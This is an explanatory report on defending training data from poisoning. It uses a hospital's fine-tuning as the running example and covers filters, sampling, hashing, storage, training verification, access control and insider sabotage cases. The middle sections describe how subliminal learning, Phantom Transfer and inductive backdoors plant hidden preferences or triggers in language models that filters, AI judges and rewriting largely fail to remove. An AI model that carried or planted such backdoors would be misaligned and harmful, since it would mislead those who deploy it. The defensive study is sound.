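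The formula assumes that every submitted document reaches the filter, that 250 documents getting past it are enough for the attack to work, and that the filter has the same chance of catching each document, independently of the others. The last assumption is the weakest, because an attacker would probably generate the documents from a common pattern, and a filter tends to catch nearly all such documents or nearly none. An attacker who knows how the filter works can also submit only documents that pass. A developer can't reliably estimate t for a new attack design from a 99% catch rate measured on last year's attacks.

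A good filter also warns the hospital of an attack, provided somebody reads its logs. At a 99% catch rate, it would reject 24,750 of the attacker's 25,000 submissions. A sudden cluster of rejections from one source is a reason to remove that source, including the files that passed.

False alarms are the defender's main problem. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned files but also wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and the attacker's 25,000 files are mixed into 100 million good ones. The filter flags about 1,025,000 files, of which only 2.4% are poisoned. At 30 seconds per file, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to review them. Most developers would delete the flagged files unread and lose a million good documents.

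The rate may be higher than 1% in practice. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a clean set of short answers. A filter that counted unusual words flagged 3.6% of the answers, and an AI model that looked for suspicious themes flagged 7.8%. At the higher rate, the hospital would have to review or discard 7,800 of 100,000 good notes. Because such filters pick out unusual text, the losses would probably be heaviest among notes on rare conditions.

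### How many documents people would have to read

Reading a random sample works at some scales and not at others. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, each document in the sample has a 0.00025% chance of being one of them. The chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^n

and this reaches 95% when n is about 1.2 million. At a minute per document, the reading would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 years for one person. The calculation also assumes that the reader always recognises poison. A reader who recognised it half the time would need twice the sample. Even a successful search would find only one or a few of the 250 documents, although one example might help staff to search for the rest. Banerjee and Aarne likewise warn that sampling and manual inspection become less useful as datasets grow.

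The hospital is in a better position because its dataset is small. If 50 of its 100,000 notes are poisoned, a sample of about 5,800 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reading that sample would take roughly 100 hours, which a hospital could reasonably spend on a model that doctors will rely on. A sample of 300 notes would have only a 14% chance of containing a poisoned note.

Provenance records reduce the work of checking when there is already a reason for suspicion. If one clerk wrote 2,000 notes, including all 50 poisoned ones, reading about 115 of her notes would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned one. Reviewers would need a record of who wrote each note to pick out hers.

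### Training data that looks harmless

Recent experiments have produced poisoned training data that may contain nothing a filter or a reader could recognise, contrary to what has been assumed so far.

Cloud and colleagues reported the first of these effects, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design. In one example, the researchers told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes acquired the preference anyway and named cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

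Subliminal learning almost disappeared when the researchers trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o, which suggests that the teacher and student must share the same starting weights. An attacker would therefore need to know or guess which base model the victim was going to train. The 2026 paper's explanation also ties the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

Phantom Transfer, an attack that Draganov and colleagues developed from subliminal learning, works across different families of models. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular target (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) and to give short answers to about 52,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset. They then removed every answer that matched any of roughly 100 word patterns linked to the target, or in which another AI model detected the slightest favourable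 sentiment in any of three checks. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, such as one that converted 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

The researchers fine-tuned several student models on these answers, then asked each one to name its favourite religion, leader or country, using 50 variations of the question. Students trained on clean answers almost never named the target, but most of the others named it often.

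The team then tried to protect the students with three separate defences, each stronger than any real defender could use. In the first, an AI model called the "informed judge" had a full description of the attack and its target, and removed any answer it suspected. In the second, an AI model rewrote every answer in the dataset. In the third, the team trained a classifier on real poisoned examples for the same four targets. The table shows how often one student, GPT-4.1 Mini, named the target after each defence. The first column of figures is a control in which the team deleted 10% of the answers at random.

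| Target | Random deletion | Informed judge | Rewriting | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers, which is no better than the false-alarm rates on clean data. By the earlier formula, a catch rate of 5.8% would force an attacker to submit only about 6% more material. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and rewriting as marginal. That is fair for the judge but understates the effect of rewriting, which cut the Reagan figure from 78% to 24%. Rewriting is still not a dependable defence, because the figure for the United Kingdom went up. With only 50 questions per test, differences of a few points mean little.

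The word-count filter and an AI judge without special knowledge both found every example of an older backdoor that used an obvious trigger word. Phantom Transfer seems to survive filtering because the preference is spread thinly over thousands of answers, perhaps in slight habits of wording. The researchers have not identified which features carry the preference.

The attack's success also depends on the percentage of the dataset that is poisoned, which limits who can use it. In the main experiments, every answer was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, the percentage of poison mattered rather than the number of poisoned examples, so 2,000 poisoned answers in 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Clean data therefore dilutes this attack, whereas Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. An outsider planting web pages is unlikely to reach such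 a percentage, but a supplier who writes a whole fine-tuning dataset would reach it easily.

A version of the attack with a trigger also worked when half of a 50,000-example dataset was poisoned. The student models then favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor rewriting prevented this. All these tests used fine-tuning on short answers, and the team did not formally test whether human readers could spot a pattern.

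An inductive backdoor is another way to hide poison in harmless examples. The model infers the behaviour from a pattern across many examples, though no single example shows that behaviour. Betley and colleagues described such backdoors in 2025 and, according to Draganov and colleagues, also showed that training on facts about Hitler could make a model adopt a Hitler persona.

Filters did much better against two datasets from that research. An informed judge found every poisoned example in both, with a false alarm rate of 0.07% or less. A word-count filter found every example in the Hitler dataset but none in the Israeli dishes dataset. Draganov and colleagues had similar success with two reconstructed attacks that hid a code in ordinary-looking answers, once the judge had the codebook. These results show that the data contains a detectable pattern, but a hospital might miss it because it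 would not know which pattern to look for.

No later filter appears to have overcome Phantom Transfer. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, or analysing which concepts a dataset encourages, but they present these as promising directions rather than tested defences. Questioning the finished model was more useful than filtering its data. An AI judge flagged a problem in every test of a model with the ordinary version of the attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on models with a trigger.

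Until better tools exist, the record of how the data was made may be more informative than the data itself. In both subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer, the researchers gave the teacher model a preference through a plain instruction. Someone reading the model's answers would probably notice nothing, but anyone who saw the instruction would recognise the attack at once.

### Bought, labelled and machine-generated data

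The hospital might want 10,000 example summaries to teach its system the right style, and it could generate them with an AI model or buy them. Generating them in-house lets it control the instructions, but not any preferences the generating model already has. If it buys them, it depends on the supplier's account of how they were made. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the generating model should come from a different family than the model being trained, although Phantom Transfer shows that this does not always prevent preferences from being passed on.

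Attackers can also tamper with labels. If a contractor marks 10,000 notes as urgent or routine, someone there could change the labels without touching the notes, and hashes of the notes alone would still match. The hospital could ask its own clinicians to relabel a random sample without seeing the contractor's answers, but ordinary mistakes would hide a small attack. If honest labellers disagree with the clinicians on 2% of notes, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 disagreements. Fifty malicious labels among the 10,000 would raise the expected number to about 25, a difference that chance alone often produces. Staff would do better to look for a pattern in the disagreements, such as a shared phrase or a single labeller behind most of them.

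Base models are the hardest purchase to check. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single organisation can practically vet all the public datasets and outside models it uses. The paper is the final report of a backdoor-detection programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because buyers rarely see the training data.

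A buyer therefore has to ask the supplier for evidence. Besides hashes and provenance records, the NSA and its partners recommend proof that filtering works and a formal certificate that the data or model is free of known compromised material. The table applies this advice to the kinds of data the hospital might buy.

| What the buyer asks for | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
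| Signed hashes that cover every item and its label | The delivered files are the ones the supplier prepared | Whether those files were clean |
| The source and collection date of each item | Whether the item came from a lapsed domain or a risky snapshot | Whether the supplier's records are true |
| Filter results on a test set that the buyer provides | The catch rate and false-alarm rate for the attacks in the set | Performance against other attacks |
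| A code identifying the labeller of each item | Whether one labeller's answers are unusual | Collusion, or several people using one code |
| The model and full instructions behind generated data | Whether the stated instructions contain anything suspicious | Undisclosed instructions and existing flaws in the model |
| A list of the datasets and earlier models behind a base model | Whether a known compromise could have reached it | Compromises that nobody has discovered |
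| A certificate that the product contains no known compromised data | Who takes responsibility if the claim proves false | Everything the supplier doesn't know |

Only the first and third requests produce evidence the buyer can test directly. The others depend on the supplier's honesty and record-keeping, although false records give the buyer grounds for a complaint. The word "known" weakens the certificate, because a supplier that has never looked for poison can sign it truthfully.

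Banerjee and Aarne count both filters and provenance records as data auditing, which they consider significantly underdeveloped, so many suppliers may have little evidence to give. A hospital also has limited bargaining power with a large AI developer. The agencies advise caution before using a model that comes without assurances about its training data. The hospital may therefore reasonably choose a somewhat weaker base model from a developer that documents its data.

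### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Buyers also depend on the platforms that host models and datasets. Hugging Face, from which the hospital might well download its base model, discovered an intrusion by AI agents in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform).

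Later findings were consistent with this. According to *Hugging Face breach*, an account by the security vendor Elastic Security Labs, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the intruders accessed was a set of solutions to cybersecurity challenges, held in five datasets. The company still had no evidence that they had altered other hosted models or datasets. A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that investigators found no unauthorised change in the software the company shipped, and no sign that the intruders had written to a database from the machines examined.

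The blog post rightly describes these findings as limited, because investigators can report only on the machines and logs they examined. Even if the intruders altered no packages, they may have had the access to do so. If the hospital had recorded a hash of its base model in June, it could have checked a new download against it in August without relying on the investigation.

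## Storing datasets so that changes are noticed

Admitted files may wait weeks for a training run, and the hospital will want to keep them for years afterwards. During that time, anyone who can write to the storage can undo the earlier checks by altering the files. Hashes and signatures make such changes detectable with little effort. Whether the hospital can prevent the changes or recover the original files depends on the kind of storage.

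### Hashing and signing a dataset

The hospital can fix a dataset in five steps.

1. Hash each file. With SHA-256, a common standard, every hash is 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the file.
2. Combine the hashes in a tree. A program joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash remains. This structure is called a hash tree or Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Changing any file changes the root.
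3. Sign the root. The person responsible uses a private key (a secret number) to produce a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signed statement should include the dataset's version and date.
4. Keep the signed root apart from the data, on a system that the people who edit the data cannot change.
5. Recheck before each run. A program rebuilds the tree from the stored files and compares the new root with the signed one. If they differ, the NSA and its partners advise aborting the training and auditing the whole database.

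Computing a hash requires no secret, so an intruder who could edit both the files and an unsigned root would replace the root with one that matches the edited files. Signing the root prevents this unless the intruder also has the private key. The intruder could still restore an old version of the dataset along with its old signed root, and the signature would be valid. The hospital therefore needs a protected record of which version is current.

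A single hash of the whole dataset would detect the same changes, but a tree also lets someone check one file without reading the others. Suppose a dataset contains files A, B, C and D. An auditor checking A can recompute the root from A, the hash of B, and the combined hash of C and D. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the proof size for one document among n as log₂ n hashes. For a million files, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. An auditor could confirm that one patient's note was in the training set without seeing anyone else's.

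The tree also helps staff find a change. They compare the old and new trees from the root down, following the branch that differs until they reach the altered file. For a million files, the tree has about 20 levels and takes up only about 64 megabytes.

A full recheck still has to read every file. If the hospital added a million scans averaging 15 megabytes each, the recheck would have to read 15 terabytes, which takes just over two hours at 2 gigabytes per second. Someone could change a file after the check but before training reaches it, so it's safer for the training program to check each file again when loading it.

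### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows that data hasn't changed since someone signed it, but it doesn't show that the data was sound at the time. A signature might even make staff less likely to find false notes already in the dataset, because they may be slower to question data they consider verified.

The hospital should therefore sign the original export as well as the cleaned dataset. If it signs only the cleaned dataset, it can't tell whether someone altered the export before cleaning began. Signing the export shortens the unprotected period but can't reveal changes made to a note before the export was signed. The NSA and its partners also want each person who revises the data to sign the revision.

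### Labels, file lists and other material to cover

Hashing only the raw notes leaves several other ways to change what the model learns. The signed dataset should also include:

- Labels, such as "urgent" or "routine".
- File lists, which tell the training program what to load. Someone could leave out every note about one drug, or list a false note 50 times.
- Processed versions, because the model trains on the cleaned text. The NSA and its partners advise storing each lasting change, such as a cropped image, as a new entry with the change documented.
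- The split between training and test data. An attacker could remove the test cases that would reveal a problem.
- Filters and their settings. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could swap a filter for a less accurate one, or corrupt the data its developers used to build it. They suggest testing filters with known malicious samples, which the hospital should do on a separate copy of the data.
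- Checkpoints, since a training run that resumes from an altered checkpoint inherits the alteration.

Someone can do a lot of damage by changing only a dataset's labels, as an experiment with traffic recordings shows. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips and trucks only 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars and left the sound unchanged. Across three training runs, the models classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

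Overall accuracy didn't reveal the attack because so few of the test cases were trucks. If a class makes up a share β of the test cases, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most β. For trucks that is 2.7 percentage points, which Dahme considers within the normal variation between training runs. A model that always answered "car" would still have scored about 84%. Similarly, if 3% of the hospital's notes were urgent, a model that missed every urgent one could score 97%.

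In a second attack, Dahme also stamped a small bright square on the spectrograms of the relabelled clips. The network learned from these spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. Dahme intended the square to act as a backdoor trigger, but the model misclassified 94.87% of trucks with or without it. The false labels had already caused these errors, so the experiment never produced a backdoor that stayed hidden until its trigger appeared.

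The table gives Dahme's view of which controls would catch each attack. Most entries are judgements rather than test results, though Dahme also built a hash tree that rejected a poisoned file list.

| Control | False labels | False labels with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | No | No |
| Accuracy for each class | Yes | No |
| Hashes of label files | Yes | Partly |
| Hashes of spectrograms | Yes | Yes |
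| Signed files at every stage | Yes | Yes |
| Automated search for unusual features | Partly | Yes |
| Visual inspection of spectrograms | Partly | Yes |

Two entries in the table don't match the experiment. The first attack left the spectrograms unchanged, so hashing only those files would not have caught it. Accuracy for each class would have caught the second attack too, because the model got nearly all ordinary trucks wrong. It would miss only a backdoor that didn't change how the model classified ordinary trucks. Dahme also writes that no single control catches both attacks, although two rows of the table list controls that do.

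The experiment was small, with one network and probably only about 39 trucks in the test set. Its highest poisoning rate also required 192 relabelled trucks, more than the roughly 182 that Dahme reports in the training data. The arithmetic on rare classes still holds, so the hospital should check accuracy for each class and include labels in the hash tree, both of which take little effort. In Dahme's design, each hash at the bottom of the tree covers a clip's identifier, label, recording and spectrogram, so changing any of them changes the root. This would reveal labels altered after signing, but not false labels that a contractor supplied from the start.

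### Choosing where to keep the data

Ordinary versioned storage keeps the old version of a file whenever someone saves a new one, so staff can see that the file changed and retrieve the earlier version. However, an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can usually delete the old versions.

Write-once storage prevents files from being altered or deleted until a set date. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers it in two modes. According to AWS, users with a special permission can still delete a locked file or change its lock in governance mode. In compliance mode, no user can overwrite or delete a locked file, including the root user who controls the account.

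A lock applies to one version of a file, so an attacker can still save another version under the same name. Dell's storage system ECS copies Amazon's design, and Dell's *ECS objects under object lock retention still can be deleted* explains that the new version becomes the current one, while the locked version is kept as an older version. A training program that requests the file by name would load the attacker's version. The program should request an exact version, and the hash check provides a second safeguard.

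An append-only signed record is a log of changes that lets people add entries but not remove them unnoticed. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The NSA and its partners recommend such a record partly so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. Someone who controlled the whole log and its signing keys could still rebuild it. To prevent this, Dahme suggests publishing the dataset's root in a separate append-only log, such as a public one. If the root was published in March, someone who stole the signing key in May could sign a poisoned dataset but couldn't pass it off as the March version.

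Some records must last for decades, and in that time a quantum computer could break the signature methods now in common use, which would let an attacker forge old provenance records. Dahme and the agencies both recommend newer signature standards designed to resist quantum attacks, but SHA-256 hash trees do not need replacing.

Separate copies help the hospital recover the data and let staff check one copy against another. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the copies in different geographical locations and rehashing them regularly. The copies should also have different administrators and should not synchronise automatically, or someone with one stolen password could change them all. If two copies differ, staff can use the signed root to tell which one is unchanged.

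| Storage | What it prevents | What it only reveals | Correcting or deleting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary versioned storage | Accidental loss of earlier versions | New versions and when they appeared | Easy to correct; staff must delete every old version |
| Write-once, governance mode | Changes by most users | New versions saved over locked ones | Possible early, for users with special permission |
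| Write-once, compliance mode | Changes by any user until the lock expires | New versions saved over locked ones | Corrections need a new version; early deletion is almost impossible |
| Append-only signed record | Nothing by itself | Alterations to the data or its recorded history | Corrections become new entries; old entries remain |
| Separate copies | Loss of the only good copy | Differences between copies | Staff must repeat every correction and deletion |

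Deletion is the hardest of these problems for a hospital, because the law may require it to remove a patient's record. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that an append-only database may conflict with the need to delete old material. Staff can also think they have deleted something when they haven't. According to AWS, a simple delete command in Amazon's system adds a marker and removes no data.

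One compromise is to lock files for a short time and keep extending the lock while the dataset is in use. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* confirms that users cannot shorten a compliance lock, so a three-month lock would delay deletion by up to three months. If staff forgot to extend the lock, the files would lose this protection when it expired.

The hospital could also encrypt each patient's files with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete them. If the hash tree covers the encrypted files, it remains valid, although the hospital still needs a new file list for the next run. Whether destroying the key counts as deletion depends on the law.

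Patient details should stay out of the permanent log, which needs only hashes. Even a hash can reveal what a short note says, because someone can hash likely versions of the text until one matches. Adding a random number to the note before hashing prevents this, provided the hospital keeps the number secret and destroys it along with the note.

### Model weights during training

The hospital can hash and sign a finished model's files like any others. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change at every step during training, so there is no stable reference hash to compare them with.

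Saving a full record of training would take too much space. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 notes, 32 at a time, so that one pass through the notes takes 3,125 steps. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the weights takes 14 gigabytes, and saving one after every step would require about 44 terabytes. A full record would take even more space because it would also include other numbers that the training program uses to calculate each update.

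Hashing each copy of the weights instead would save space but show only whether someone later altered a saved copy. Checking whether a training step was legitimate requires repeating it with the same data and settings. The result usually differs slightly because of small variations in how the hardware calculates, so a method known as proof-of-learning allows a margin of error. In cleverhans' *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a step passes if the repeated result falls within about a hundredth of the typical difference between two independently trained models. An attacker might hide a small change inside that margin. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, try to control the hardware variation itself.

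For now, the hospital can sign each checkpoint when the training program saves it and verify the signature before resuming from it. This detects a swap in storage, but not tampering by the training program before it saves the file. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that widely used standards do not sufficiently address checkpoint integrity. It recommends protecting checkpoint storage as strictly as an organisation's most privileged systems.

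### Signed models

Signing finished models is now practical. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. The software works with models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). By May 2026, version 1.1.1 also supported signing keys held in separate hardware devices, which make the keys much harder to copy (OpenSSF package page, *model-signing 1.1.1*).

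Some large distributors have adopted the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF's case study *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, has also integrated the format.

To verify a download, the hospital has to specify whose signature it expects. Otherwise an attacker could sign a poisoned model under another name, and the signature would be valid. The instructions in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore require both the signer's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it.

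The hospital can use a valid signature to confirm that the named publisher signed these exact weights, but not to find out what data produced them. A publisher that had unknowingly trained a backdoor into its model would sign it in good faith. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, lists traceable origins as a goal the project is still working towards.

### Proving which data a model was trained on

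Ideally, a buyer could check a developer's account of the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to do this. The developer gives a trusted checker the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, and the checker tests whether they are consistent with one another.

Part of the method ties the training run to the dataset through its random seed, the number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The developer must calculate the seed as

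s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a number the developer chooses. Changing one character in any document produces a different seed and a completely different order, so the developer can't finish a run and then claim to have used another dataset.

The checker also tests how well each checkpoint has memorised the documents the model had supposedly just seen:

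memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

Choi and colleagues found that a model's memorisation of a document rises immediately after the model trains on it, then gradually fades. If the rise is missing, the model probably didn't train on that document when the developer claimed. A checker can repeat a suspicious stretch of training between two checkpoints and compare the results.

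The seed and memorisation tests require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training when the checker samples 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues tried their methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The memorisation test could detect that a developer had left out 5% of the data in one stretch of training.

Undeclared extra data is harder to catch, and it matters more for poisoning. The checker can't test whether the model memorised a document that nobody disclosed. Repeating the training would reveal the addition, but only if the checker repeated the stretch where it was used. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches between checkpoints, so repeating two at random would find an addition confined to a single stretch 11% of the time. Large additions cause an unusual jump in the weights that shows which stretch to repeat, but small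 ones may not. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

The checker also needs access to confidential data and weights, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the method does not apply when the data is not fully known before training. The method could still cover the hospital's periodic updates, because Choi and colleagues allow a new seed for each sufficiently large batch of data.

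*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that addresses the problem of added data. The system keeps a signed, append-only record of every update, including hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also replays a random selection of updates to check whether the declared data produces the recorded result. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

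With 1% of updates replayed, the system detected almost every attack large enough to count as effective poisoning by the standards of earlier research. Liu and Sharma spread these attacks evenly through training, which helps detection. If undeclared data affects k updates, the chance of replaying at least one is

1 − 0.99^k

For 250 poisoned documents in 250 separate updates, this chance is 92%. For 50 poisoned notes in a fine-tuning run, it is about 40%, and the hospital would have to replay nearly 6% of updates to reach 95%. An attacker could also pack the documents into fewer updates, though Souly and colleagues found that this takes more documents. If the poisoned notes are already in the declared dataset, replaying the updates will not reveal them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) likewise calls verification of training hollow without credible claims about the data.

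The practical version of the system also depends on a deliberately obscured program that runs alongside training and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't imitate, extract or alter this program. This is a strong assumption because the developer controls the machine and may be the one trying to cheat.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove much of this reliance on trust. They let someone verify a calculation without repeating it or seeing the private data behind it. Liu and Sharma consider them too slow for practical training, citing a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* likewise describes recent work as beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs. A method in the thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* can also check how much the training data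 overlaps with records the data's owner has authorised, but only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models.

If the hospital paid an outside company to fine-tune its model, it could at least test whether the company had used its notes. In *vTune*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues do this by adding a few harmless backdoor examples to the customer's data. If the returned model responds to the triggers, the company almost certainly trained on at least part of that data. The company could still have added data of its own. The hospital would also have to keep the triggers secret and make sure they could never affect a patient's summary.

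## Limiting who and what can change data or a training run

Hashes and signatures help staff notice a change after somebody has made it. Access rules reduce the number of people and programs that can make one. These rules have to cover the training code, its settings and even the order of the examples, as well as the data, because all of them affect what a model learns.

### Who needs which rights

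OWASP recommends separate areas for preparing data and for training, each open only to the people who work there. The table applies this advice to the hospital. "Write drafts" means proposing a change that takes effect only after other people approve it.

| | Quarantined data | Controlled store | Code, settings and random seeds | Checkpoints and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectors | Write | None | None | None |
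| Reviewers | Read, approve | Read | Read, approve | Read, approve |
| Training jobs | None | Read | Read | Read, write new files |
| Engineers | Read | Read | Write drafts | Read |
| Administrators | None | None | None | None |
| Automated agents | None | None | Write drafts | None |

No one listed in the table can write to the controlled store. A small admission program copies a dataset there after reviewers approve it, and any change to that program also needs approval.

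The scheme follows the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the access its task requires. A training job, for example, needs to read the notes but not change them, so it gets read-only access. A malicious software library running inside the job can then damage that run's checkpoints but can't poison the stored dataset for the next run.

The scheme also separates duties, so that nobody can approve their own changes. A collector who deliberately downloads false text still needs a reviewer to approve it. OWASP advises having different people write, review and release the instructions and feedback data that shape an AI agent's behaviour, and the same division suits training code.

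Administrators are the weak point in the table because they manage the accounts and could grant themselves any right, even though they need no access to the notes or the models. The hospital can require approval for new rights and send an alert about each one to someone outside the IT department.

Credentials (passwords, keys and the tokens that programs use in place of passwords) should expire quickly. If a thief copies a credential at a random moment before it expires, a one-year credential will work for another six months on average, and an eight-hour credential for another four hours. Quick expiry helps most when someone has left a credential in a file and forgotten it, and less when an intruder controls an engineer's computer and can collect a new credential every morning.

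None of this stops a records clerk from writing false notes, since that takes no access to the store or the training code.

### Approval by two people

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any change to a dataset, any update to a data filter and the release of any new model. Before a release, they also want an independent check that the model matches the approved checkpoint, and a record of who approved it, what tests it went through and how it should behave.

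At the hospital, approval could work as follows:

1. An engineer submits a change and the reason for it.
2. Software calculates a hash of the exact change.
3. Two people other than the engineer read the change and sign the hash, each with a physical key of their own.
4. A program applies the change only if the hash still matches and the signatures come from two different people.

Because the signatures cover the hash, the engineer can't get a harmless change approved and then substitute a different one. The physical keys make it harder for someone with two stolen passwords to act as both approvers.

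Two reviewers catch more malicious changes than one only if both read each change carefully. If each would miss a malicious change 30% of the time, and they judged independently, both would miss it 9% of the time. In practice, the second reviewer often trusts the first, so the true figure may be closer to 30%.

Reviewers can't read 100,000 notes before approving a new version of the dataset, so they need a summary of how many notes it adds, removes and alters. If an update should only add 5,000 recent notes but also alters 50 old ones, the summary makes that obvious, and the reviewers can read all 50.

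### The ByteDance case

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with his colleagues' training runs. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said that he had disrupted a research project but had not affected its commercial projects or large models. It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million US dollars (The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024)).

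According to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

Tian admits interfering, but he and ByteDance disagree about how much. In a podcast that month, he said he had used an AI model to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs, about five times in ten days. He said the other intern had been taking computing resources from colleagues. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports that he rejects the word "poisoning" and says he never touched anyone else's experiments. ByteDance's internal notice described malicious changes to code in June and July 2024.

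Former colleagues published a much more serious account on the day the podcast came out, alleging that the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July and damaged two projects. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their evidence. The earlier target was a small image-generation project that kept its processed text on a shared drive. Someone allegedly added noise to the text while the usual monitoring figures still looked normal. The lead researcher spent weeks adjusting settings, and training recovered only after he downloaded a clean copy and locked its permissions.

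The later target was a large video model. On 30 July, an engineer found an altered file in a standard software library on one of the training machines. The file controlled which examples each machine read and in what order. The altered version used the machine's clock instead of a fixed random seed, so the model trained on some examples dozens of times and missed many others. It also meant that nobody could replay a run to find the fault. Login records showed that only Tian and the people responsible for the machine had used it. The next day, the team reportedly found sabotage scripts in his personal directory.

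As Huxiu warns, this is one side's account, and Tian had not publicly answered the new details. ifeng checked the identities of three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the video project's paper, which supports the document's origin but not every claim in it. The login records are weaker evidence than the scripts because they show that Tian had access but not what he did with it.

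If the account is accurate, the sabotage lasted so long partly because it resembled ordinary faults. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) notes that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that defective chips can produce wrong results without any error message. A team used to such failures will naturally replace a machine before it suspects a colleague. Tian also attended the meetings where the team discussed its suspicions, according to his former colleagues. The hospital should therefore compare its library files with signed hashes early in any search for the cause of an unexplained fault, and share the details of that search with only a few people.

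### A login that nobody cancelled

Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that in September 2024 an engineer in Beijing deleted 89 terabytes of another department's files, including years of training material and several models. His department had moved its data to new servers and told staff that it would give up its rights to the old ones, but a month later his old login still worked. He looked for his department's files, found none, and then used the highest administrator rights to run a forced deletion on the games department's directory. He went home while it ran, and maintenance staff stopped it 17 hours later.

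The engineer said he had thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors concluded that he was making room to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

If the deletion ran at a steady pace, it removed about 5.2 terabytes an hour. An alarm that stopped it after ten minutes would have limited the loss to less than one terabyte. The company was bound to notice a deletion on this scale, but it might never have found out if he had used the same rights to alter 50 files.

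### Exposed credentials

Outsiders can gain an insider's rights by finding a credential that someone published by mistake. In 2023, the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had shared open models through a storage link on a public code site. The link, which was set to expire in 2051, gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. It also let anyone overwrite or delete the files, so an attacker could have replaced the models that other people were downloading.

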